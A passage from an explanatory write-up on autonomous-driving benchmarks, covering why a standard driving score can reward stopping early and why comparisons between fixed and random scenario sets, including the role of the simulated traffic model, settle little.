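The validation routes average 12.4 kilometres and need a different scoring rule, because the ordinary driving score can fall as an agent drives further. Suppose an agent hits another car every 3 kilometres on a 12-kilometre route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. It scores 0.5 × 0.6² = 18% if it stops halfway, but only 0.6⁴ = 13% if it finishes. The last row of the table uses a normalised score that avoids this effect.

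### What these comparisons cannot settle

None of these results isolates the effect of using fixed rather than random scenarios. Fail2Drive compares two fixed lists. Bulat and colleagues chose every width and traffic gap in advance, and their seeds varied only the surrounding events. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are also fixed, and they differ in almost everything else.

The Leaderboard comes closest to a random test because it places its background cars at random. But it also differs from critical configuration testing in the length of the drive, the hazards, the software driving the other cars and the method of judging an accident.

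A benchmark with "random" in its name may still use a fixed list of scenarios. Peng and colleagues tested agents on a random nuPlan set and a difficult one, but each set contained the same stored scenarios for every agent, so comparing the two sets shows only the effect of choosing harder scenarios.

A test comparing fixed and random scenarios would also have to use the same traffic model for both. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) scored agents on two lists, Random1k and Interactive1k, with several kinds of simulated traffic. On one list, the agent SMART scored 28.1 when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and 10.0 when they were cautious learned drivers. On the other list, it scored 48.1 and 32.9, respectively.
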